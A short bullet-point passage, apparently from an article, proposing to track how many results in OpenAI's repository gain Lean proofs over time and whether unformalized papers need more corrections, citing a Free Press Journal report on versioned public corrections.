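- **Formalizations and corrections over time.** OpenAI's repository already allows a version of this test. The Free Press Journal reports that corrections will appear as new versions and that earlier versions will stay public. Anyone can therefore track what share of the results has a Lean proof after six months or a year, and whether the papers that lacked one needed more corrections.
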